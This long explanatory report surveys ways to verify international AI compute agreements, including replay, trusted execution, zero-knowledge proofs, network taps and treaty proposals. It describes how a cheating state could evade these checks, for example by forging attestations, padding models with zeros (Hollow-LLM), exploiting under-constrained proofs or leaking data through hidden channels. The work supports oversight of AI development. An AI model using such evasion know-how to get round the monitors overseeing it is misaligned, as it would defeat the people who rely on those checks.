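Nuclear arms control shows how hard mutual trust is to achieve. An inspector may want to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but the radiation measurements that would show this also reveal secrets of its design. Engineers have tried having a computer read the detector and show the inspector only a pass or a fail. The owner fears that the computer will leak the measurements, while the inspector fears that the owner has rigged it to display a pass.

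Researchers have worked on this for three decades and failed at anything more complex than extremely minimal chips, according to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, published the working draft in 2026. One of the researchers' systems, CIVET, runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect. Another, TRIS, uses custom hardware for a single task, analyzing a compressed radiation spectrum.

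Both sides need proof that a chip has no hidden vulnerabilities, which is difficult to provide. Tests show only how the chip responds to the inputs tested, and a saboteur can design it to misbehave only on a secret input. Inspecting the inside of the chip may not reveal sabotage either. Cankaya cites a demonstration in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing its dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. They added no components and left the layout unchanged, so the sabotage was nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. He also quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, which makes it much harder for both sides to trust than a warhead detector.

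### Can a state rely on a rival's chip maker?

Trusted execution relies on more outside parties than the other routes. A Verifier that accepts an attestation trusts the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it, whoever signs the firmware, and whoever holds the root key at the end of the certificate chain. It also relies on guards or seals to stop the Prover from extracting a key. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that the guarantee covers only chips with the right features, which excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

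Suppose China wants to verify a training run in the United States on Nvidia chips. The US government could order Nvidia to certify a signing key that exists outside any chip, or could steal what it needs to certify one itself. China could not tell reports signed with that key from real ones.

If the United States verifies a Chinese run on the same chips, the manufacturer is on the Verifier's side, and the Chinese Prover has to worry that the chips contain a hidden channel for leaking its secrets. If the chips came from a Chinese maker such as Huawei, the manufacturer would be on the Prover's side, and the Verifier would have to worry about the chips instead.

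Cankaya concludes that rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own governments. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic about domestic uses. He considers confidential computing probably good enough for commercial models, and describes a trial in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed how several organisations could inspect a program and then run it on their private data without revealing the data to each other. But he warns that these products were not designed to withstand great powers, and that it might be foolhardy to rely on them against the United States or China.

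The main reply is that states need not accept a vendor's secret design. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip verification, but they propose a research programme to address these problems. Engineers would publish designs for the parts that handle secure boot, confidential computing and protection against tampering. After extensive vetting, leading chip makers would build those parts into their products. Inspectors would then scan finished chips to check whether the layout matched the published design.

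An open design for the security parts would help considerably, because they are much smaller than a whole GPU and experts on both sides could search them for flaws. But scanning the layout would miss sabotage such as altered dopants, and an open design can't show that nobody kept a copy of a chip's private key. Each chip could generate its own key while officials from both states watched, and both states could sign the key's certificate. That would remove one company's power to certify a false key, though both states would still have to trust the circuit that generated it. These measures would not make existing chips trustworthy.

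Harack suggests doing the sensitive checks in a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The Prover would train on hardware that produces commitments the Verifier can believe, then bring the matching data to the neutral site. This would protect the Verifier's secrets too. For example, a test of whether a model can help design biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a Prover that knew the questions could train its model to pass. Both sides would still have to trust whoever designed and made the neutral site's chips, but guarding one building is easier than guarding every data centre in a country.

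### Who controls the replay hardware?

Replay doesn't require the Verifier to trust the chips that did the training, but someone has to supply the chips that repeat it. Shavit assumes a replay cluster whose hardware both sides trust. If two states can't agree on such a cluster, one of them will have to accept the other's.

If the Verifier controls the hardware, it knows exactly which program is running and can examine the code, data and weights. The Prover can isolate the room containing the hardware to stop leaks, but Cankaya thinks keeping hidden channels below kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them.

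Isolation protects weights much better than it protects ideas. At 1,000 bits a second, the 16-bit weights of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 205 years to leak, but a ten-page description of a new training method, at about 20,000 characters, would take less than three minutes.

If the Prover controls the hardware, its secrets are safe, but the Verifier learns much less. It can check that the hashes of the replay's inputs and outputs match the record, but not that the declared code produced those outputs from those inputs, because a rigged machine could copy the outputs from the record. The Verifier also can't read the code or search the data for forbidden material.

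The Verifier could still limit how much data enters and leaves the machine and how long each job takes. These limits may help enforce a ban on training models in a data centre, since training must carry a large amount of changing state from one job to the next. The Verifier would learn little from them about whether a permitted training run used the declared data.

Cankaya describes a way to use fast commercial chips for replay without trusting them. The Verifier builds a small, simple device called an instructor, which sends the claimed inputs, but not the claimed output, to the fast chip, called the executor. The instructor then compares the executor's result with the claimed output. Without access to the claimed output, the executor has to do the computation to match it.

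This works against a chip maker that cannot predict which segments the Verifier will check. But a Prover already knows the answers and could store them in an executor it supplied. Each side therefore needs its own executor, or at least one whose memory it has wiped.

### An audit without a shared chip

Cankaya combines these pieces in a design for two states that trust each other very little. He assumes that each government has the best hackers in the world and may be colluding with all of its domestic companies. His main rule is that the two states should never both have to trust the same digital device.

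The audit begins with network taps on the links that carry data into and out of a group of AI servers. Each tap hashes small groups of network packets without interpreting their contents. Its logic is fixed, so nobody can reprogram it remotely. It sends only hashes out of the building, without timestamps, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden signal. Each side instead records for itself when a hash arrives.

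The Prover has good reason to distrust the Verifier's taps, which have access to all of the Prover's traffic. A passive splitter in the optical fibre therefore gives the Prover a copy of everything a tap sends. The Prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the tap added nothing.

A tap might also hide a message in the brightness or timing of its light pulses. To prevent this, the Prover converts the signal to electricity and back to light before forwarding it, and can send it in batches or at random intervals. Another splitter returns a copy of the forwarded signal to the tap, so the Verifier's equipment can check that the Prover didn't alter the hashes.

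The Prover keeps the original traffic, or the means to reproduce it exactly, along with a manifest of what each group of hashes represents. The Verifier can later pick some hashes at random and demand the data they were computed from.

The data go into a sealed evaluation room inside the Prover's facility. The Verifier's requests enter through a one-way link. The room contains at least three small computer systems, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. They should come from different supply chains and share as little code as possible, so that one flaw doesn't affect them all.

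Each system receives the same inputs, checks them against the hashes, repeats the computation and tests whether it complied with the rules. An answer leaves the room only if the systems agree, and both sides see it. If the checks find no problems, the answer may contain only the hashes the Verifier asked about.

The Prover fails the audit if it can't produce the right data. If the replay gives a different result, or the systems disagree, the two sides have to investigate. A Verifier could leak one bit by deliberately making its system disagree, because the missing answer conveys information. Cankaya therefore proposes a limit on such failures, after which the Prover may treat them as suspicious.

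Both sides still have to trust some parts, including the optical splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures that stop anyone from bypassing them, but these are much simpler than computers. A simple splitter is two or more glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. If a closer examination would destroy a part, the design lets either side swap it out and take it to a laboratory.

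The TrustGuard project offers some precedent for a small device controlling a larger one. Its researchers built a prototype "sentry" that repeated a processor's arithmetic before letting the results out. The sentry's logic took only 3,543 lines of hardware code, so formal verification was realistic. TrustGuard relied on one trusted sentry, whereas Cankaya wants each side to have its own.

### Deterring a cheat who must stay hidden

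Cankaya's design doesn't try to make every violation impossible. He assumes a covert adversary, a term from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell for a cheat that, like Shavit's Prover, must avoid being caught. In Cankaya's version, cheating is deterred when

(chance of detection) × (cost of being caught) > (expected gain)

If a state would lose 20 times as much from being caught as it hoped to gain from cheating, a detection chance above 5 per cent should be enough to deter it. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of detection, a state that cheats 60 times has a 95 per cent chance of being caught at least once.

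That independence is doubtful because, as Cankaya notes, a state could rehearse attacks in secret on a copy of the system and use only the most reliable ones. An attack that works once might then keep working. He replies that the attacker would still have to get past every layer of defence at the same time while making the Verifier's devices produce believable records.

Deterrence also depends on what happens after a mismatch. A hash may fail to match because of cheating, a cosmic ray or a software error. If the Prover can always blame a malfunction, it has less to fear from being caught, but if the Verifier treats every error as a violation, false alarms will destroy the agreement. Both sides would need to test the system for typical errors and agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches. Cankaya does not specify that procedure, although his argument for deterrence depends on it.

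The design also suits inference better than training. A few hundred chips can answer users' requests on their own, so taps on their outside links can capture the important traffic. During training, thousands of chips exchange gradients over much faster internal links, so either the monitored area would have to contain the whole cluster or the taps would have to sample those links.

The evaluation room would also need to be larger than the three racks that Cankaya suggests could be enough. Replaying 4.6 per cent of Llama's training at the speed of the original run would take 768 H100s, so three independent systems would need 2,304. At $30,000 per GPU, they would cost about $69 million. A longer delay or more frequent checkpoints would reduce the number of GPUs needed.

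Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and to take weeks or months to install. Nobody has built it yet. Engineers still need to make a fixed-logic version of the device that removes hidden signals from network traffic, and to show that passive splitters work on the fastest links under realistic conditions. These tasks mostly require existing technology, which gives the design an advantage over trusted execution, since chips that both sides trust may require a scientific advance.

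### What does a proof leave to trust?

A zero-knowledge proof fits unilateral trust well. The Prover generates the proof on its own machines, so no rival's device handles the weights, and the Verifier checks it on a computer it chooses. Both sides still have to agree on the statement being proved, and trust the software and mathematics that connect that statement to the proof.

Because numbers in a finite field wrap round, a careless proof of a compute limit could hide a violation. In a field of 101 numbers, a Prover that used 60 units of compute in one month and 50 in the next could "prove" a total of 9, well below a limit of 100. To prevent this, the programmer has to add constraints that keep every sum too small to wrap round.

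A missing constraint of this kind is easy to overlook. Every honest proof still passes, so ordinary tests don't reveal it, and only a cheat who looks for the gap will benefit from it. Experts call a constraint set with such a gap under-constrained.

Real systems use larger fields, but their numbers are larger too. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for proving inference in a field of about 2³¹ numbers. One sum inside a language model can reach 2³⁰, close to the limit, so Solberg proves bounds for every operation. Llama's total of 3.8×10²⁵ operations is about 2⁸⁵. To represent that total in a field of 2³¹ numbers, the Prover would have to split it into at least three parts, and the constraints would have to handle every carry between them correctly.

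Table lookups can fail in a similar way. A common method adds up a fraction for each lookup. In a field of size p, adding the same fraction p times gives zero, so a false value used exactly p times would add nothing to the sum. A single sequence of 16,384 tokens in Sable needs about 700 billion lookups, over 300 times the size of its field. Solberg therefore divides the lookups into groups too small for this to happen.

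A correct proof may also establish less than it seems to. Song describes an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which the Prover fills a nominally large model with zeros or simple patterns, so that running it takes little computation. The proof shows that the committed weights produced the output, but not that the Prover did as much work as the model's size implies. A state could use such a model to make its chips appear busy while they trained something else.

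Song's own system shows why the Verifier has to read the statement closely. With its default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation in each category wrong and still pass. This threshold would be far too loose for a treaty. Song chose it to catch a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model for the advertised one, which tends to make much more of the computation wrong.

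The Prover's main risk is that the proofs reveal its weights. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg warns that about 20,000 of them would be enough to leak the weights of a closed model. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, but one commitment can safely serve only 688,127 batches, so the Prover needs to count batches and make a new commitment before reaching that limit.

### How much can formal verification settle?

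Formal verification can find errors that tests miss. Researchers write definitions and theorems in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks every step of the proofs. *ArkLib* is a Lean library of proof systems verified this way.

Anthropic and its partners used Lean to prove soundness, completeness and zero knowledge for FlashProve. According to Solberg, these theorems cover the protocol, but the C++ and CUDA programs that implement it have only been tested. Song adds that the Lean proofs of zero knowledge cover single requests but not yet batches, which FlashProve uses to reach its highest speed.

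The effect of a bug depends on where it is. A bug in the proving program can't make a correct checking program accept a false statement, because the Verifier checks only the finished proof. But it could expose the Prover's weights, for example by reusing a random number meant to hide them. A bug in the checking program or the constraints could cause the Verifier to accept a false statement.

Song has also formalised much of FlashProve-Next in 696 Lean declarations, which cover parts of the checking program. But no machine-checked proof shows that the software that builds the constraints matches their mathematical description, so the software could still leave out a constraint that matters.

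A theorem may also not mean what its readers think it means. In *VEIL*, Dalal, Hemo and colleagues formalised a method for adding zero knowledge to other proof systems, with AI writing most of the Lean code. They warn that no formal guarantee ties their Lean statements to their paper or to any program, so people have to compare them. According to Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the paper's new arguments run to thirty pages. Lean can check that a theorem follows from its definitions, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, but if a definition is wrong, a correct theorem can be irrelevant.

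Rival states could reduce the remaining risk by each writing a checking program from the same specification. Song has already published two such programs, in different programming languages. If a proof had to pass both programs, a cheat could not succeed by exploiting a coding error in only one. An error in the shared specification would still affect both.

The sampled-proof design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also relies on taps to connect the proofs to real hardware, so it again raises the question of who trusts the taps. Cankaya's cross-checks would help there too. He treats zero-knowledge proofs as a possible replacement for the evaluation room once they become efficient enough, but not for the taps.

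### The cryptography statement of December 2026

All three routes use cryptography, and some of it may be weaker than experts believed. Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*).

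The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, 2026). The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a widely used standard (relayed by Bloomingbit, *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*, 2026).

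The effect on AI verification depends on which algorithms turn out to be weak. Attestation is exposed to any weakness in older signature methods, because Nvidia's H100, Intel processors with TDX and AMD processors with SEV-SNP all sign their reports using elliptic curves. These signatures are secure only while it is impractical to work out a private key from the matching public one. If that became practical, a Prover could forge reports without opening a chip, and owners might have to replace hardware that can't switch to another method.

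Some proof systems also depend on elliptic curves. Liang and colleagues built zkLLMPoT with code from an earlier system, zkLLM, which uses the curve BLS12-381. Solberg and Song classify zkLLM's commitments differently, but both types they name rely on elliptic curves. If the mathematical problem underlying these commitments became easy to solve, a Prover could commit to one set of weights and later open the commitment as another.

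FlashProve, Sable and the Merkle trees in replay use hash functions instead. One of the unaffected US standards, the signature method SLH-DSA, is also built from hash functions such as SHA-256. This is mildly reassuring, but SLH-DSA can remain secure even if someone finds two files with the same hash, whereas a commitment can't. A cautious Prover and Verifier could require commitments under two unrelated hash functions, so that a forger would have to break both at once.

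Hash functions also differ in how long experts have studied them. Poseidon, which the sampled-proof design uses, is newer than SHA-256. Solberg avoided newer functions like Poseidon, accepting more work to make one fewer assumption.

If a method fails, old evidence may not all be equally affected. A Verifier can still rely on an attestation it stored before anyone could forge one, provided it can show when the report arrived. A commitment is more vulnerable because a Prover can wait until the method fails and then open the commitment falsely. Outsiders cannot tell which of these risks, if any, has become real until the companies or governments name the algorithms.

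### What each side relies on

The table separates what each side must trust individually from what both must trust. Any method that checks only a sample also needs that sample to be chosen honestly and at random.

| Route | The Verifier relies on | The Prover relies on | Both must trust | Mathematical assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on a shared cluster | The cluster's designer, factory and guards not to allow false results | The same parties not to allow leaks | The whole cluster | Hash functions |
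| Replay on the Verifier's hardware | Its own chips and software | Isolation of the room and inspection of everything that leaves it | The room's enclosure and links | Hash functions |
| Replay on the Prover's hardware | The Prover's chips, apart from limits on data and time | Its own chips and software | The equipment that enforces the limits | Hash functions |
| Replay with cross-checked devices | Its own taps and replay system, and inspectors | Its own replay system, checks on the taps, and inspectors | Optical splitters, one-way links and enclosures | Hash functions, and signatures if the taps sign their hashes |
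| Trusted execution | The chip's designer, factory, key holder and firmware signer; inspectors; whoever reviews the training program | The designer and factory not to have built in a leak | The chip | Hash functions and signatures, often on elliptic curves |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | The constraints and its own checking program | Its own proving program and the zero-knowledge guarantee | The specification of what the proof covers | Hash functions or elliptic curves, depending on the system |
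| Zero-knowledge proofs of samples | The constraints, its own checking program and the taps | Its own proving program, the zero-knowledge guarantee, and the taps not to leak | The specification, and the taps unless both sides cross-check them | Hash functions, including Poseidon |

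## Why have treaty proposals mostly chosen replay?

Governments have not yet had to choose between these kinds of trust, so the only choices so far are in researchers' treaty proposals. The proposals often include replay, but only one of the eight main ones since 2023 makes it the central check on training.

### What eight proposals rely on

Shavit's proposal uses replay, but it also depends on the chips. Their firmware logs snapshots of the model's weights that the replayed transcript must account for, and the chips must run only firmware signed by their maker. Shavit expected that a Prover with unlimited physical access could defeat these protections, so inspectors would also check a sample of chips for signs of tampering. He dismissed cryptographic proofs as too inefficient for the largest training runs.

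*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, none of which is replay. A country can use five of them on its own, such as satellite imaging and tracking chip imports. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, and the other two depend on features built into chips. The inspectors would read training transcripts and chip logs but would not re-run anything. Wasil and colleagues considered the chip features a long-term goal, partly because so many chips already in use lacked them.

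*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart completed in November 2024, treats replay as an important option that would take one to five years to develop. Replay requires a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They are more hopeful about limiting the bandwidth between small groups of chips and about adding a secure processor beside each existing chip. They discuss trusted execution mainly as a way for one country to test another's model, and doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a state.

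Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three use security features built into AI chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Replay belongs to the sensor layer. A trusted cluster re-executes declared jobs, and power readings help show whether those jobs account for all the computing done. Baker and colleagues thought on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but warned that insecure chips might need replacing. They estimated that proofs of whole training runs were far from feasible.

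*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Its summary presents two approaches to "verifiable confidential computing", so it is closer to trusted execution than to replay. Plan S, a 2025 draft agreement from MIRI, would limit the size of training runs by tracking AI chips and verifying what they do.

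AI 2040's *Plan A*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (July 2026) explains that almost all AI chips would be at monitored sites, where auditors would confirm that the monitoring equipment was in place and intact. That equipment would take one or two years to develop. The plan is to verify inference first and training later.

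Most recently, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure as complementary, and notes that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

| Proposal | What it mainly relies on | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit (2023) | Replay, with logs from chip firmware | Replay |
| Wasil and colleagues (2024) | Inspections, intelligence and chip tracking | None of the three |
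| Scher and Thiergart (2024) | Bandwidth limits, secure add-on processors and replay | Mixed, leaning towards custom hardware |
| Baker and colleagues (2025) | Six layers, including chip features and replay | Mixed |
| *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) | Confidential computing | Trusted execution |
| Plan S (2025) | Chip tracking and checks on how chips are used | None singled out |
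| AI 2040 (2026) | Monitored sites, with inference verified before training | Open, since replay and proofs can both check inference |
| Shih and colleagues (2026) | Oversight, proofs and infrastructure together | Mixed |

One proposal therefore relies mainly on replay, one on trusted execution, and none on zero-knowledge proofs. Four others combine several methods or leave the choice open, and two do not single out any of these three methods.

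Replay does lead in a narrower sense, because researchers usually turn to it when they explain how to check that a declared job took place. Shavit does so, as do Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues, and Cankaya in his design for a sealed evaluation room.

Treaty proposals have mostly chosen replay partly because a treaty that limits training has to account for what all the large clusters were doing, not just for one run. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre explains enough of its chips' use that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. Replay suits this method because it can confirm many kinds of declared work.

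Counting operations is complicated, however, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run that needs 10²⁵ operations in theory might use 1.5×10²⁵. A cheat could falsely claim to have repeated calculations and use the spare 5×10²⁴ operations for something else.

### Old chips and foreign chips

Replay can check work done on chips that have no special security features. This mattered in 2023, when companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Shavit warned that many of these chips lacked the features his framework needed, and that governments might be unable to upgrade them or even find them.

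He expected old chips to become less important as newer ones outpaced them. Their share of the world's computing power will certainly fall, but they will still be able to do as much work as before. Baker and colleagues assumed the industry had 4 million H100s when they estimated the cost of replacing them. At the speed per chip that Meta achieved with Llama, 5% of those chips could perform 10²⁷ operations in about five months, enough to match the largest known runs of 2026.

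Replay's ability to work on old chips is less of an advantage than it first appears. The Verifier still needs independent evidence of what the chips did, or the Prover could leave a run out of its declaration. Shavit relied on firmware for that evidence, and old chips may not support the firmware. Network taps and power meters avoid this problem because engineers can attach them to existing clusters. Trusted execution already works on the H100, but it isn't secure enough when the Prover owns the building. Replay will therefore keep some advantage until states retire or seal the older chips.

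Replay also means the two sides don't have to trust the same chip maker. If each side has its own replay system, as in Cankaya's design, neither has to accept a signature that the other side's manufacturer might have forged. This advantage should last as long as the two sides are rivals. It is an advantage over trusted execution but not over proofs, which the Verifier can check on any computer.

If China replayed an American run on Huawei chips, though, the two sets of chips would round differently, so either the Verifier would have to accept results within a tolerance or the Prover would have to train with slower arithmetic. Shavit expected that keeping a compatible replay cluster might be "quite challenging". Buying the same model of chip as the Prover would solve the rounding problem, but the Verifier would again have to guard against the chip's manufacturer.

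### Cheap samples and slow proofs

Replay was also preferred because checking a random sample of segments repeats at most a few per cent of the computation. Shavit wrote that a Prover would accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more readily than one of 20 per cent. He also drew on arms control, where demanding the strictest possible checks can make states less likely to comply.

Zero-knowledge proofs could not compete with replay when Shavit wrote in 2023, or when Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025. Scher and Thiergart wanted checks to be "zero-knowledge", but they mostly used the term for a trusted data centre that reports only whether a declaration is correct. Such a data centre protects secrets with guards and secure hardware rather than with a cryptographic proof.

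The comparison changed in 2026. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues removed, in principle, the advantage that sampling gave replay, and FlashProve made proofs of inference much faster. By May, researchers at the meeting described in *AViD Workshop 2026* were discussing proofs, recomputation and confidential computing side by side.

Of the reasons for choosing replay, the slowness of proofs depended most on when the proposals were written. It mostly no longer applies to inference, because a Verifier can now check random replies with tolerable overhead. It still applies to pre-training, where a government that had to verify a frontier run today could attempt a replay but would have no proof system to use.

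### Rules that change later

A Verifier can use a stored training transcript to answer questions that nobody thought of when the run took place. Suppose a treaty at first limits only the number of operations, and three years later the parties also restrict training on data about dangerous pathogens. If the Prover has kept its transcripts, the Verifier can test old runs against the new rule. An attestation from trusted hardware is less adaptable, because it covers only what the training program recorded at the time.

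Scher and Thiergart point out that replay can verify practically every property of a run, including its architecture, settings and data. They also expect the general method to keep working after major changes in how developers build AI, although the details would need adjusting. Bandwidth limits and power measurements depend more on current practices, such as having chips exchange large amounts of data during training.

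Replay also lets the Verifier surprise the Prover. In Shavit's scheme, the Prover must commit to its transcript before it knows which tests the Verifier will run, and the Verifier can build up a secret collection of tests. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, also keeps some of its methods secret. But a Prover would want to examine any program before giving it access to the model's weights, so the tests might not stay secret for long.

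This flexibility is a lasting advantage over attestation, but other methods share some of it. A Prover that has kept its committed data can produce a zero-knowledge proof of a new claim years later. An international authority could also update the secure processors that Scher and Thiergart favour to enforce new rules on future runs.

Flexibility may also make governments less willing to sign a treaty. The Verifier could use a transcript to answer almost any question, so a government that hands one over has to trust the Verifier to ask only the agreed ones. With a zero-knowledge proof, the Prover knows in advance exactly what it will reveal. A state that worries more about espionage than about future rules may therefore prefer zero-knowledge proofs.

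### Are replays like arms inspections?

States already accept inspections in other fields, which might make replay easier to negotiate. Wasil and colleagues cite the New START treaty, which provided for 18 on-site inspections of American and Russian nuclear forces each year. The IAEA puts numbered seals on nuclear material to reveal tampering. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a country that suspects a violation can request an inspection at short notice.

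Shavit argued that monitoring need not require an enormous bureaucracy. He imagined 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. To catch a run of about 10²⁵ operations within a month, with 90 per cent probability, inspectors would have to sample about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, the work would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

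That calculation covers visits to chips but not the replay that follows. Inspectors under New START counted warheads and confirmed that weapons had been dismantled, but they did not ask for the designs. Replay requires the Prover to put its code, data and weights into another machine. Scher and Thiergart warn that in a tense future these might be among a government's most sensitive information, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons.

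The precedents therefore support counting chips, sealing machines and watching doors. These measures would help with any of the three methods, so the precedents give little reason to prefer replay. Familiarity is the weakest argument for replay, although it helps explain why Wasil and colleagues emphasize inspections so much.

Scher and Thiergart make a related but more persuasive argument, that access can substitute for technology. A government that lets inspectors read the code running on its chips needs neither a proof system nor a new secure processor. Replay falls between relying on access alone and relying on new technology, since it uses mostly existing computing methods but requires a great deal of access. It appeals most to people who expect the political will to exist before the engineering is finished.

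### From replaying training to replaying inference

In 2026 some researchers began to argue that the first treaty should pause training and verify only inference. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes this verification as establishing that monitored chips run only permitted models. A Verifier could recompute a random sample of replies or demand zero-knowledge proofs of them, and would also need a way to detect undeclared computing. Plan A starts with this approach and adds verified training later.

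Starting with inference has strong practical advantages. A model's weights don't change while it serves users, so the Verifier needs one copy of them instead of thousands of checkpoints. A few machines can recompute a reply, and Cankaya has shown that ordinary inference software often gives exactly the same results when rerun.

Inference also needs far less communication than training, which gives the Verifier a second safeguard. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing data centres into "pods" of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and slow links between pods. The published FlashProve timings imply that an H100 serving Llama 4 Maverick processes about 8,000 tokens a second, so a pod of 128 would process about a million. At four bytes per token, a 4 MB-a-second link could carry all of that text.

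Such a link would almost stop a large training run. Each copy of Llama 3.1 405B also occupied 128 chips, but by the estimate used earlier it had to send about 2.4 TB at every training step. At 4 MB a second this would take a week, compared with about six seconds for a full step in Meta's cluster. Even if a cheat combined the pods' results only once every 500 steps and compressed them to one byte per weight, each exchange would take 28 hours, after 50 minutes of computing.

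Training on a single pod would also be slow. At Meta's speed per GPU, 128 H100s would take about six years to perform 10²⁵ operations.

A bandwidth limit strict enough to prevent training might also prevent permitted uses that involve images or video, which need more bandwidth than text. Researchers may also find ways to train with much less communication. Scher and Thiergart still thought that engineers could introduce the limits within a year, using existing technology and without seeing any code.

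*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests further obstacles, such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes to erase a newly trained model before anyone could copy it out. Over a 4 MB link, copying Llama's weights would take more than two days. The wipes would also have to cover the servers' ordinary memory and any storage drives that engineers hadn't removed. The paper also suggests recomputing enough of the output to limit hidden data to less than 0.01 per cent of it.

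According to the same article, any one of these measures would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. Developing new algorithms to work around them might take at least a year, unless AI greatly accelerated the research. Governments could use that time to build better verification. The one-year estimate is a guess, and the exception for AI-driven research may be important.

Inference-first verification would also make a pause much less expensive. David (in Somerville) (2026) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that, because verification tools are not ready, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Working tools would let the data centres reopen to serve customers. Governments might agree much more readily to a pause that leaves existing AI services running.

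Lui objects to putting all or most of the technical and political effort into this plan. She still sees some use in inference-only verification, and she does not want researchers to work only on verifying training. She argues that the two methods support different agreements. Inference-only checks can help enforce a pause on training, whereas training verification would allow some training to continue within agreed limits, though it is arguably harder to build.

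The politics of late 2026 support her caution. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland disagrees and wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, then negotiate a deal such as Plan A or Plan S. If Amodei's view prevails among governments, they may want to slow training without stopping it, and tools that only recognise inference would be of limited use.

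Plan A proposes verifying inference first, but it will eventually need training verification too, because it expects many companies to continue developing more capable models slowly and in the open. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the work on training verification should wait. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect their proof system to take about three years, so if work began only after a pause had started, governments might be unable to permit even safe training for years.

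Reinforcement learning creates a further difficulty because it uses inference to generate the model's attempts at each task. A monitored data centre could run an approved model, send its replies out openly, and let a hidden cluster train on them. Recomputing the replies would confirm that the approved model had produced them, but it wouldn't show how they were used afterwards.

Even perfect checks would cover only the monitored chips. Under Plan A, at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips would be at monitored sites. If China had the equivalent of a million H100s, up to 15,000 of these could be unmonitored, nearly as many as Meta used for Llama.

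Some of those who wrote Plan A have also proposed a simpler first step for companies. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies report how much computing they devote to purposes such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which work on new capabilities falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's computing.

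Dean and Larsen concede that their basic auditing method could not withstand the pressure to cheat during a slowdown. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all computing, a company with a million H100s could hide the work of 60,000 of them, enough to repeat Llama's training in 18 days. That margin might be acceptable for slowing a company that works mostly in the open, but it would be far too loose for a treaty in which rivals agreed to ban training.

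### Should proofs or custom chips come first?

The main alternative to starting with replay is to build better tools that avoid replay's dependence on access. Scher and Thiergart describe one option, a family of custom hardware designs called Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEGs. In the version they expected soonest, engineers would put a small secure processor beside an existing AI chip and seal both in an enclosure that destroyed the chip if anyone tampered with it.

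The processor could count the chip's operations, compare its memory with the declared work, or encrypt its communications so that only approved chips could read them. It might also require a licence that a regulator had to renew. If the protections held, inspectors would not need to know where each chip was, a large advantage over replay.

The drawback is that both sides must trust the processor and its enclosure. Cankaya's nuclear examples suggest this is hard even for simple chips. Licensing adds a political problem, because a state would give an international body the power to switch off its AI chips. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A replay cluster can report a violation but cannot disable anything, which may be a lasting reason for states to accept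 it.

Chip makers could also produce chips that run inference well but are very inefficient at training. Scher and Thiergart found that existing inference chips were not restricted enough, since engineers could probably adapt some of them for training without much effort.

Supporters of zero-knowledge proofs want to verify training without any special AI chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue for this partly because they expect a deployable proof system to be ready years before custom verification chips. Proofs would also remove the need for a replay machine that both sides trust.

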